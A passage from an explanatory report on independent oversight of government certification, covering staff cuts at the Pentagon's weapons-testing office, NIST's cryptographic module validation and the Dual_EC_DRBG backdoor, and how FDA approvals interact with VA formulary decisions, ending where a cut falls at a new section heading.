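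The office's deputy directors had held a rank roughly equivalent to a two-star general's. Lower-ranking staff without supervisory posts took over those roles on top of their existing jobs. They presumably find it harder to disagree with the services when everyone else in the room outranks them.

The officers also worried about the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for building prototypes and fielding weapons quickly without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported the officers' concern that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

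GAO concluded that the cuts reduced DOT&E's capacity and made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not confirm any case of this, but that is weak reassurance, because weapons take years to develop and DOT&E is one of the main bodies that would have documented the faults.

### Would the services' own testing be enough?

The former senior official who told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe also said that a change to testing standards would be more serious, and that Hegseth's order didn't appear to include one. Seven months later Congress created the alternative pathway, which has no initial operational test, so the official's reassurance applies less well to programmes on it.

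It also depends on the services keeping their testers. In an August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how he had accounted for the services "reducing their test and evaluation capabilities" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They gave no figures for those reductions.

Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required, "especially the annual report", which had run to 498 pages for 2024. DOT&E still produced its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March 2026, two months later in the year than the previous one. Quade wrote in it that the office had kept its "objectivity and independence" and that he had worked to support the Secretary's acquisition strategy. That is an awkward aim for an office that is supposed to give an independent view of the weapons the strategy delivers.

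### What could Hegseth change without Congress?

Hegseth could change the number of staff, their ranks, the contracts and the acting director on his own authority. DOT&E could drop programmes it had added at its own discretion. None of these changes required a vote, and together they determined how closely the office could examine a weapon.

The defense secretary could not abolish the office or remove the requirement that it report on a system before full-rate production. But the requirement is only for a report, and a few overworked officers can meet it with a less thorough one.

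The permanent director still needed Senate confirmation. At her hearing in July 2025, the nominee, Amy Henninger, promised "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). POGO reported that she declined to commit to the office's custom of adding programmes when Congress asks. The Senate confirmed her in December, 53 to 43, in a single vote on dozens of nominees, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard’s new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025). She took office on 23 March 2026, after acting officials had run DOT&E for about 14 months.

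Congress's response was mixed. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025 that the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". In that December's defence act, Congress required a budget request that covers contracts with research centres such as IDA, but it also created the alternative pathway. Congress directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and the office had not done so by May 2026.

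POGO found that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security". That is hard to accept, because the reports were already unclassified and public, and the files were still online in August for anyone who knew their addresses. The law requires an unclassified annual report, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

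The current oversight list also moved behind a login that requires a government access card. Yet the office had approved a version for public release as recently as 21 May, according to DOT&E's *Publications* page. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to send them DOT&E's analysis of how many people it needs. The office was still working on that analysis when GAO finished its review in June.

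## How does the government validate cryptography, and how did a suspect algorithm pass?

Before a federal agency may use an encryption product for unclassified information, a private laboratory must test it and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, must certify it. This separates the tester from the user more fully than in weapons testing, where the military services run their own trials. The system still failed badly once, when NIST adopted a standard in 2006 that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose output the NSA could very probably predict. By the time NIST drafted a version without the generator in 2014, it had certified dozens of products that contained it. The laboratories were independent of the NSA, but the NSA had designed the generator and urged NIST to keep it in the standard.

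### From laboratory to certificate

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, creates keys and handles digital signatures. It can be a chip, a whole device or a piece of software. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 includes encryption software from Apple, self-encrypting drives, radios, firewalls and security devices for postage meters.

NIST founded the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in July 1995 with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. That agency also does Canada's signals intelligence, so a body that both protects and intercepts communications has been on the certifying side from the start. The programme tests modules against a standard called FIPS 140, now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. A module goes through these steps:

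1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and pays its fee, which varies from one laboratory to another.
2. Each algorithm in the module has to give the right answers in a separate NIST test.
3. The laboratory tests the module against FIPS 140 and sends its report to NIST.
4. The laboratory pays NIST a "cost recovery" fee, and government reviewers take up the report when they have time. They send comments, which the laboratory and the vendor have to answer.
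5. NIST issues a numbered certificate, which names the exact version of the module.

A cryptographic module must be certified before an agency can use it to protect data. NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection", so data encrypted with it is treated as unencrypted for legal purposes. A 2002 law removed the statutory waiver for this requirement, though agencies may instead use modules approved for classified information, according to an archived NIST page.

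The certificate covers only the module. A vendor can build a validated module into a larger product and advertise it as "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. A vendor may also call a product "compliant", which means only that the vendor believes it meets the standard.

All of this is conformance testing. NIST decides which algorithms are good enough when it writes the standards.

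### Who approves cryptography for secrets?

The NSA approves cryptography for classified information. It depends on classified systems itself and is part of the Defense Department, one of their main users. The certifier therefore belongs to the community of users, an arrangement the validation programme avoids.

This combination seems fairly safe for classified systems, because a weak algorithm would expose the NSA's own secrets. The agency also relies on some of the same algorithms as other users, since it has approved a subset of NIST's algorithms for information up to Top Secret, according to NIST (2016).

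The NSA's incentives are different for civilian products. It collects foreign communications, and companies around the world build NIST's algorithms into what they sell. A flaw that only the NSA could exploit would help it collect intelligence, while other people would bear most of the risk, so it matters whether the NSA or NIST writes the civilian standards.

### The struggle over civilian standards

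In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive called NSDD-145. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from the American privacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memo by Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director. Brooks wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, which made the agency's director responsible for the security of all American information systems and removed the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, from that role.

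Congress reversed this with the Computer Security Act of 1987. Its text, *Public Law 100-235 (H.R. 145)* (U.S. Congress, 1988), made the Bureau responsible for federal computer system standards and let it draw on the NSA's technical advice. The Secretary of Commerce would issue the standards. The President could reject or change one, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees promptly. To block a standard, the NSA would therefore have to persuade the President to do so in public.

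The two agencies then negotiated a memorandum that gave the NSA an easier route. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral W.O. Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed it in March 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). The memorandum created a working group with three members from each agency to review planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the President through the National Security Council. Nobody could act on the matter in the meantime.

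Under these terms, the NSA could hold up a proposal just by continuing to disagree, though it had no formal veto. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO that NIST appeared to have granted the NSA "more than the consultative role envisioned in the act". The President might stop a standard before the Secretary of Commerce issued it, and Congress would then not get the notice the Act required. NIST replied that the clause covered only proposed research projects in new areas. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay work that NIST thought worthwhile.

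NIST had also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of "trusted" computer systems without re-evaluating them. Socolar acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, and that NIST might exercise strong control regardless of the wording. Whether it did depended on whether NIST had the people and the will to disagree with the NSA.

### How could someone predict Dual_EC_DRBG?

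Encryption needs random numbers, especially for keys. Computers usually collect a little physical randomness and use a formula called a pseudorandom generator to turn it into a longer stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it produces an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, and others are sent openly across the network. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can calculate every later output, including any used as keys.

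Dual_EC_DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a number *s* means adding together *s* copies of it. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has dozens of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from the result.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q. If *x*( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

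- output = *x*(*s*Q)
- next state = *x*(*s*P)

Someone who sees the output can't find *s*. But suppose they know a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They can recover the point *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the next state, so they can now run the generator themselves.

The same trick works with ordinary multiplication. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so *d* is 3. If the state is 7, the output is 35 and the next state is 105. Someone who knows *d* can multiply 35 by 3 to get the next state without learning that the current one was 7. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, nobody can do that division, but whoever chooses the points can pick a secret number, multiply P by it to get Q, and easily calculate *d* from the secret number.

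The real generator drops the top 16 bits of each output, so an attacker must try 65,536 possibilities. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and a little more output is enough to find the right one. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, tested this with their own Q because they did not know the secret number behind the official one. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

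Some value of *d* exists for any choice of P and Q, so nobody can tell from the points or the generator's output whether someone knows *d* and can use it as a trapdoor. Whether someone knows *d* depends on how they chose the points.

### What did NIST know?

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who helped write the standard, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He wrote that there was another way to generate Q, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other way would have made it much harder for the designers to know *d*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the exchange.

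In 2005, other cryptographers described the trapdoor to X9, a financial industry committee that was writing a parallel standard with NIST and the NSA. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and that existing devices used them and needed validation. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST explained how in an appendix but recommended against doing it. The drafts had said since 2004 that only products with the official points could get a certificate, and that rule remained.

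In 2006 two academic papers showed that the output was also biased, which should have been enough to disqualify the algorithm. NIST published the standard that June without correcting the bias. In the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten found that the NSA had asserted that no correction was needed. The obvious correction, dropping more bits from each output, would also have closed the trapdoor, and Felten thought this might be why the NSA argued against it.

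In the original version, users could mix extra data into the state, which often prevented the trapdoor attack. A March 2007 revision added a step that let the attack work anyway. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have given full protection. The choice fits the rest of the history, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since committees often choose clumsy solutions.

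Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft gave the first public warning at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said the generator's security depended on nobody knowing one number, and they could not tell whether its designer knew it. They added that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They suggested dropping more bits or choosing a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought the warning to a wider public that November. He thought the NSA's participation in NIST's standards was "not sinister in itself", but advised people not to use this generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm.

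### Why did the laboratories pass it?

The laboratories had instructions to test Dual_EC_DRBG only with the official points. If a cautious vendor had generated its own Q by a safe public method, the laboratory could not have validated the result. The tests therefore missed the flaw and also gave vendors a reason to keep it.

More thorough testing would not have helped, because a module with the suspect points conformed to the standard. An operational test would also have missed the trapdoor unless the testers knew *d*. Guarding against it required NIST, as the standard-setter, to ask how the NSA had chosen the points and to reject them unless it got a good answer.

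The laboratories also missed at least one ordinary defect. OpenSSL's validated module failed its own self-test whenever someone set it to use Dual_EC_DRBG. Bernstein and colleagues infer that probably nobody had used the generator in that module. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that more than 50 validated modules included the generator, but that this did not mean security products used it widely. RSA Security's BSAFE software library was an important exception because some versions used the generator by default. Bernstein and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the NSA paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default.

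Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also said he had told the standard-writers that others could use any parameters they liked. The claim that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use has some support, since NIST told the reviewers that the Defense Department was already using it. But if the NSA expected no other users, it had little reason to pay RSA to make the generator the default.

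### How did the standard change after 2013?

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* used documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden to report on a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The *Times* wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) quotes NIST's statement that public comments had "called into question the trustworthiness" of the default points. The first draft of the standard to omit the generator dates from April 2014 (NIST 2015).

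Nobody has published *d*, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and the history of the standard. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. By 2015 even NIST said in its slides that the points came from the generator's designers at the NSA.

The attack also works in practice. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers replaced the official points in four software libraries with points whose secret they knew, and tried to break encrypted web connections. Breaking a connection took less than three seconds on a small cluster of computers for one version of BSAFE, and between one and three hours for Microsoft's library. They posted these results in April 2014, a month before George told an audience that he had challenged critics to do this and "no one has done it yet".

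Other attackers can also exploit a trapdoor of this kind. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its network security devices, with its own points. In December 2015 the company announced that an attacker had changed its source code to substitute a different point. Because the attacker could replace the point, they did not need the NSA's secret number.

### The 2014 review

NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked its outside advisory committee to review how the agency writes cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts from universities, companies and a standards body, who each wrote an assessment.

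Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". He found no sign of bad faith at NIST. Its staff were pressed for time, and none of them was an expert on elliptic curves. In an early draft, Kelsey left a note asking someone from the NSA to check a passage because he had reached "the limit of my competence". A NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

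The Computer Security Act gave NIST the authority to reject an algorithm, but not the expertise to know when it should. The Pentagon's testing office later lost many of its experts while its legal powers stayed the same.

The reviewers wanted NIST to keep listening to the NSA, which had strengthened earlier standards. In the 1970s the NSA improved part of the Data Encryption Standard, and it later corrected a weakness in a widely used algorithm for fingerprinting files. But it also pushed to shorten the Data Encryption Standard's key from 64 bits to 56, and Felten knew of no technical justification for that. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve more outside experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice.

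NIST made several changes:

- It directed another $6 million to its work on cryptography in fiscal 2015.
- It promised to name any agency that designs an algorithm in a standard, even when the law forbids it to name the individual employees.
- It promised to publish and answer comments from other agencies in the same way as comments from the public.
- It planned an appeals process for people who believe that it has not followed its own procedures.
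- It began to revise the memorandum with the NSA. A 2010 version had already replaced the one from 1989. The text that Felten quotes from it still has the working group review techniques before publication, but without the 60-day deadline or the route to the President.

Publicly naming designers is probably the most useful change, because outside cryptographers can then examine the NSA's contributions most closely. None of the documents for the 2004 workshop named the NSA as the source of Dual_EC_DRBG.

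But most of these protections are NIST's own policy, so NIST could weaken them without a vote in Congress. The law still requires it to consult the NSA, and under the 2016 procedures technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. For the time being, NIST also kept 15 elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for digital signatures. Felten wanted NIST to choose new ones in public. The risk is smaller than with Dual_EC_DRBG, because the NSA could choose only the starting values for a formula that scrambled them. To plant a weakness, it would have had to secretly know of a class of weak curves and try starting values until one produced such a curve. NIST replied that it knew of no attacks on the curves and started a public consultation.

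### How long does validation take?

NIST began accepting modules for review under FIPS 140-3 in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process. That month NIST relaxed the process, citing the length of the queue, and announced provisional validation for modules submitted before 2024. It issued the first provisional certificates, valid for two years, in June.

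Waits were still long in 2025. An Intel module waited at least 250 days for review, starting in June of that year, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that archives certification data. The review itself took only about three more months. A module for the programming language Go entered review in December 2025, and its developers had received no comments by late February, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

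The backlog shrank in 2026. The number of modules in process was 244 on 24 July in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), 217 on 10 August in another snapshot from sec-certs, and 181 on 26 November on NIST's own list. Vendors can keep their modules off the public list, and eight had done so in November. The other 173 were at these stages:

| Stage on 26 November 2026 | Modules |
| --- | --- |
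| Waiting for review | 13 |
| Waiting for payment of NIST's fee | 3 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Comments with the laboratory | 51 |
| Comments with the government reviewers | 20 |
| Waiting for resubmission | 13 |
| Final steps | 4 |

Nine of the 13 modules waiting for review had waited less than a month. The other four, all drives from the same group of companies, had waited 11 to 16 months, and the list does not include a reason. So by late 2026 most modules no longer waited long for a reviewer, and the remaining delay was in the review itself and the exchange of comments. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later reviewers were considering the answers to their comments.

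These figures exclude the time before a laboratory submits its report. ABI Research's market analysis *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that the whole process could easily cost a vendor $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months. That estimate included a queue of nearly two years, and the backlog has since shrunk, so the whole process is probably shorter now.

Vendors also had a deadline, because NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026. Moving to the list does not revoke a certificate, but agencies are not supposed to rely on a historical certificate when buying new products. NIST lets an agency that already uses such a module decide for itself whether to accept the risk or replace the module.

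The main benefit to set against these delays is the faults the laboratories find, but the list of modules in process does not record how many. The 51 modules with comments for the laboratory to answer show that reviewers question the reports, but a comment can concern either a security flaw or a gap in the paperwork.

### Do vendors buy their certificates?

Vendors choose and pay their laboratories, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A laboratory known for being strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

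A separate body accredits the laboratories that test cryptographic modules, and government reviewers read each laboratory report before they issue a certificate. NIST collects its own fee before the review starts, so the fee does not depend on the module passing. If an outsider reports a technical problem in a validated module, NIST can remove the certificate from the active list and investigate how the laboratory tested the module. But after a first check of its own, NIST sends the complaint to that same laboratory and asks it to judge whether the complaint is accurate, even though the complaint may expose the laboratory's own mistakes.

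The tests also leave a laboratory less room for favours than an auditor has when estimating a factory's smoke, because an algorithm's answers are either right or wrong. I expect vendor payment to matter more in the parts of FIPS 140 that need judgement, such as whether the documentation is adequate. Assigning laboratories at random and paying them from a central pool would reduce the problem, as these measures seem to have done in Gujarat.

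The accrediting body, NVLAP, is a NIST programme, so one agency writes the standard, approves the testers and issues the certificates. This makes it easier to discipline a careless laboratory, but it leaves nobody else in the process to question the standard.

### Does validation delay security patches?

A certificate applies to one version of a module, so when a vendor repairs a security hole, the repaired version has no certificate until the change has gone through the programme. In the meantime, an agency can either keep the validated version with the known hole or install the repair and use cryptography that officially provides no protection. The OpenSSL bug had an obvious fix, but applying it would have altered a validated module.

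The rule is a sensible precaution because a hurried repair can introduce a new fault, but it makes less sense once attackers are exploiting the old one. Whatever its legal status, an unvalidated patch for a known hole will usually protect data better than the validated version without the patch.

NIST accepts shorter submissions for updates, which should reduce the delay, but its public list mixes updates with full submissions, so outsiders can't tell from it how long a typical patch waits. NIST is also working with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of validation, and it sped up that project after personnel changes in 2025, according to *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, by the testing laboratory atsec. Automation suits tests like these, in which a computer can compare a module's answers with the correct ones. It would not have caught Dual_EC_DRBG, because the algorithm produced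 the answers that the standard required.

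## What happens when the FDA approves a treatment and the VA decides whether to use it?

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the manufacturer may sell it in the United States, but no hospital has to use it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system, decides separately whether to put the drug on its national drug list, called a formulary. This gives veterans a second check. In 2021 the VA turned down the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, two months after the FDA approved it against the advice of its own outside experts. But both agencies answer to the same president, and both have come under political pressure over particular drugs.

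### Who decides what?

The manufacturer designs, runs and pays for a drug's clinical trials. The FDA's reviewers analyse the results, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency finds that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Traditionally, the director of an FDA drug office and the reviewers make that decision together after six to ten months, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. This requirement is stricter than the one for weapons, which can go ahead once a report arrives.

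The VA's pharmacy service then writes its own review of the evidence, called a monograph. The Medical Advisory Panel considers the drug together with senior pharmacists from the VA's regional networks. VHA (2009), a handbook from the VA's health service, describes the panel's members as practising VA doctors, VA pharmacists and clinical staff from the Defense Department. The two groups try to reach a consensus. Under an older VA directive, the panel's recommendation prevailed if they could not.

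| | FDA | VA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | May the manufacturer sell the drug for this use? | Should VA doctors prescribe it routinely? |
| Main evidence | The manufacturer's trials | The same trials, other research and the needs of VA patients |
| Usual decision-makers | Review scientists and their directors | Practising doctors and pharmacists |
| Source of authority | Acts of Congress | Mostly the VA's own directives and handbooks |
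| Effect of a refusal | Nobody may market the drug | VA doctors need permission for each patient |

The VA judges treatments that it would use itself, but others develop them and the FDA reviews them first. The VA also bears many of the consequences of a mistake, because it goes on treating the patients whom a bad drug harms. But it pays for the drug too, so it has a financial reason to reject an expensive treatment that works.

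The VA can also learn things that the trials missed. A trial may follow a few thousand patients for a year or two, while the VA serves nine million veterans and keeps records of their prescriptions, illnesses and deaths. Researchers can use these records to compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, though this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because doctors choose who gets the drug. When the VA began using the antidepressant Spravato in 2019, a spokesperson told ABC News that the department would monitor the drug's safety and effectiveness and might revise its formulary status. The VA can act on such findings in its own hospitals, but it has to persuade the FDA to change the rules for everyone else.

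### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, a drug made by Biogen, removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials, and only one suggested that the drug slowed patients' mental decline. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which a drug can qualify for by changing something reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of amyloid. Biogen still had to run a trial to confirm that patients did better. Engen (2021), in a review for Oregon's drug programme, gave the trial's expected completion date as 2030.

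The VA's pharmacists and doctors finished its *Aducanumab Monograph* (2021) in July, and the department announced in August that it would not list the drug, sold as Aduhelm. According to Reuters' *Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer's drug* (2021), the VA cited the risk of serious side effects and "the lack of evidence of a positive impact on cognition". A doctor could still request Aduhelm for a patient with confirmed amyloid, but U.S. Medicine reported that the conditions excluded people with bleeding disorders, people on blood thinners and carriers of a gene linked to brain swelling in the trials.

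The two agencies could reach different conclusions from the same trials because the FDA asked whether removing amyloid was likely to help, while the VA asked whether anyone had shown that it did. The VA's question is more useful to a doctor who has to choose a treatment now.

The VA refused Aduhelm through its ordinary procedure, which did not require the FDA's agreement. It also barred Biogen from promoting the drug to VA clinicians, which removed one source of pressure on individual doctors. The VA told Pink Sheet (*VA's Aduhelm Restrictions*) that price was not the deciding factor, but Aduhelm cost $56,000 a year, so it is reasonable to suspect that money played a part. The refusal had a limited effect because the VA did not expect much interest from its doctors anyway, and it did not help patients elsewhere. Biogen abandoned Aduhelm in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so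 nobody found out whether the FDA was right to rely on amyloid for this drug.

### Spravato

Spravato is a nasal spray derived from the anaesthetic ketamine. The FDA approved it in March 2019 for people whose depression had not improved with other drugs. VA sources told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that President Trump then urged the VA to buy it. VA officials hurried to make it available.

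In June the Medical Advisory Panel voted not to add Spravato to the formulary. VA doctors could still prescribe it, but only with prior approval for each patient and after at least two other medicines had failed. The panel did not override the FDA. U.S. Medicine notes that the FDA's own conditions already required two failed treatments, so the panel mainly added the need for prior approval.

Trump kept pushing, and in August directed the VA to buy "a lot" of the drug. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA slow to roll out new depression treatment for patients*, the VA had treated only 15 veterans with it, at seven of more than 1,200 facilities. The panel's vote was only one reason for the low number. A clinician has to watch each patient after a dose, and the VA started with clinics that already had experience with ketamine.

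The panel resisted the pressure, although the department's leaders did not. The panel's members were VA employees and its authority came largely from the department's own rules, so the leaders could probably have bypassed it. But they would have had to publicly overrule the VA's own doctors on a medical question. Publicity may also have helped the panel, since the Center for Public Integrity had published a critical story about Spravato earlier that week.

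The Hospitalist describes criticism of the VA from both sides. Some critics objected that it was using an expensive drug despite doubts about the evidence, when generic ketamine cost much less. Others objected that it was restricting a new treatment while many veterans were dying by suicide. The second objection deserves weight because rejecting a useful drug also harms patients.

### Hydroxychloroquine

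Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that Trump repeatedly promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for it, which requires weaker evidence than approval does. The authorisation let doctors give supplies from the national stockpile to certain hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's agency for emergency medicines, had requested the authorisation. Its director, Rick Bright, objected to the plan, partly because some of the imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The department transferred him to another agency, and he sought reinstatement, as the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reported. The FDA said it had tested samples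 of the imported drugs and that they met its standards.

VA hospitals did not need the authorisation to use hydroxychloroquine, because the FDA had approved it decades earlier for other diseases and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has not reviewed. This leaves a large gap in the two-stage decision. Once a drug is on the market and in the hospital pharmacy, patients can receive it for a new use that neither the FDA nor the formulary panel has judged.

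The VA's records provided an early warning about hydroxychloroquine. In April 2020, Magagnoli and colleagues compared 368 men with COVID-19 in VA hospitals. About 28 percent of those who took hydroxychloroquine alone died, against 11 percent of those who did not take it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but doctors may still have given the drug to sicker patients, so the comparison could not prove that the drug caused the extra deaths. The study still showed that a user with good records can produce evidence quickly.

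On 15 June, 79 days after the FDA issued the authorisation, BARDA asked the agency to revoke it, and the FDA did so the same day. BARDA had concluded from new evidence, including trial results, that the drug "may not be effective" (Mezher, 2020, *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*).

No agency clearly resisted the pressure when it mattered most, though Bright did and lost his post. The FDA corrected the decision once it had trial results to cite. That is better than defending it indefinitely, but an independent certifier is supposed to ask for such results before deciding.

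### The Pentagon's bid to approve its own treatments

In 2017 the Defense Department tried to gain the power to certify some of the products its troops use. It wanted to supply conventional forces with freeze-dried plasma made by the French military. The plasma helps soldiers who are losing blood and is easier to carry than frozen plasma. American special forces already used it under an experimental protocol, but the department worried that conventional forces would not have it if war broke out with North Korea.

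The existing emergency procedure covered only threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most soldiers who bleed to death have been hit by bullets or explosives. Congress therefore added a clause to the annual defence bill letting the Secretary of Defense authorise unapproved medical products for other emergencies. Kelly (2018) recounts in *Public Law 115-92* that the FDA and five of its former commissioners objected.

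The two departments settled on a compromise, and Congress passed it as a separate law. The President signed both laws on 12 December 2017, and the second repealed the Pentagon's new power hours after it had taken effect. Under Congress' *Public Law 115-92* (2017), the procedure works like this:

1. The Secretary of Defense determines that there is a military emergency, or a significant potential for one. The danger can now be anything that poses an imminent and specific threat to soldiers' lives.
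2. The Secretary of Health and Human Services has 45 days to decide whether to declare that an emergency authorisation is justified.
3. For the new kinds of danger, the Secretary of Defense has to request the authorisation of a particular product.
4. The FDA decides whether to grant it.

The Pentagon can also ask the FDA to speed up its ordinary reviews of products for such emergencies. The FDA then has to act on the request, for example by involving senior managers or giving earlier advice on trials. The two meet twice a year to discuss the military's medical projects, and the FDA's biologics centre meets the Pentagon every quarter to discuss the military's highest priorities.

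The compromise let the military choose which products came first, while the FDA still decided whether they were good enough. That seems sensible, because the military knows best what its medics need but also has the strongest reason to overrate a product it wants urgently. The FDA authorised the French plasma on 10 July 2018, seven months after the law passed. The authorisation addressed the complaint that had started the dispute, though one case can't show that the FDA always moves fast enough for a war.

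### A joint laboratory for medical AI

The VA and the FDA have also tried to test products jointly. On 30 October 2024, they announced a joint laboratory at the VA for health care AI tools. Companies would test their products on an isolated set of VA data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA announces creation of new AI testing ground with FDA* (2024). The VA's health chief, Shereef Elnahal, said this would quickly evaluate products from both agencies' standpoints.

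There is a good case for such a laboratory. A diagnostic program that works on one hospital's tidy data may fail on another's, and the VA could supply realistic records and clinicians who know how doctors would use the tool. But the VA might help a company improve a product, come to want it, and then contribute to the evidence the FDA uses to judge it. The FDA could limit this risk by keeping its own reviewers out of the joint work and asking for results from other hospitals.

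The agencies expected to need about six months to settle the details. In *FDA And Department Of Veteran Affairs Set To Launch Virtual Lab* (2024), published a week after the presidential election, the law firm Akin Gump doubted that the plan would survive the change of administration. Neither agency seems to have announced the lab's opening since. The VA has kept adopting AI. *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the department was expanding its use of AI while retiring dozens of older projects.

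### Do industry fees compromise the FDA?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their products, and these fees now fund well over half of its work on human drugs. Critics argue that an agency will be lenient with the companies that pay its staff.

The simplest version of this argument is weak because a company pays the FDA when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and can't take its business to a more lenient regulator. The FDA also pools the money and chooses the reviewers, much as in the reformed audits in Gujarat. The laboratories that test encryption products have more reason to please a customer than the FDA does.

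The fees also give the industry a less direct kind of influence. Congress has to renew them every five years, as it did in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Reauthorization Act of 2017 (FDARA, P.L. 115-52)*, 2017), and the next renewal was still pending in November 2026. Hobbs expected the industry to help get it through Congress (*Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026), so the FDA depends on the companies' political support as well as their money. Before each renewal, the FDA also negotiates its review deadlines with the companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data. If they were right, the harm came from rushing to meet the deadlines in the fee agreements, and a regulator funded entirely by taxes could make the same mistake under a deadline set by Congress.

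Replacing the fees with public money would remove the industry's influence over the budget but give politicians more. Recent events make that change less attractive.

### What changed at the FDA in 2025 and 2026?

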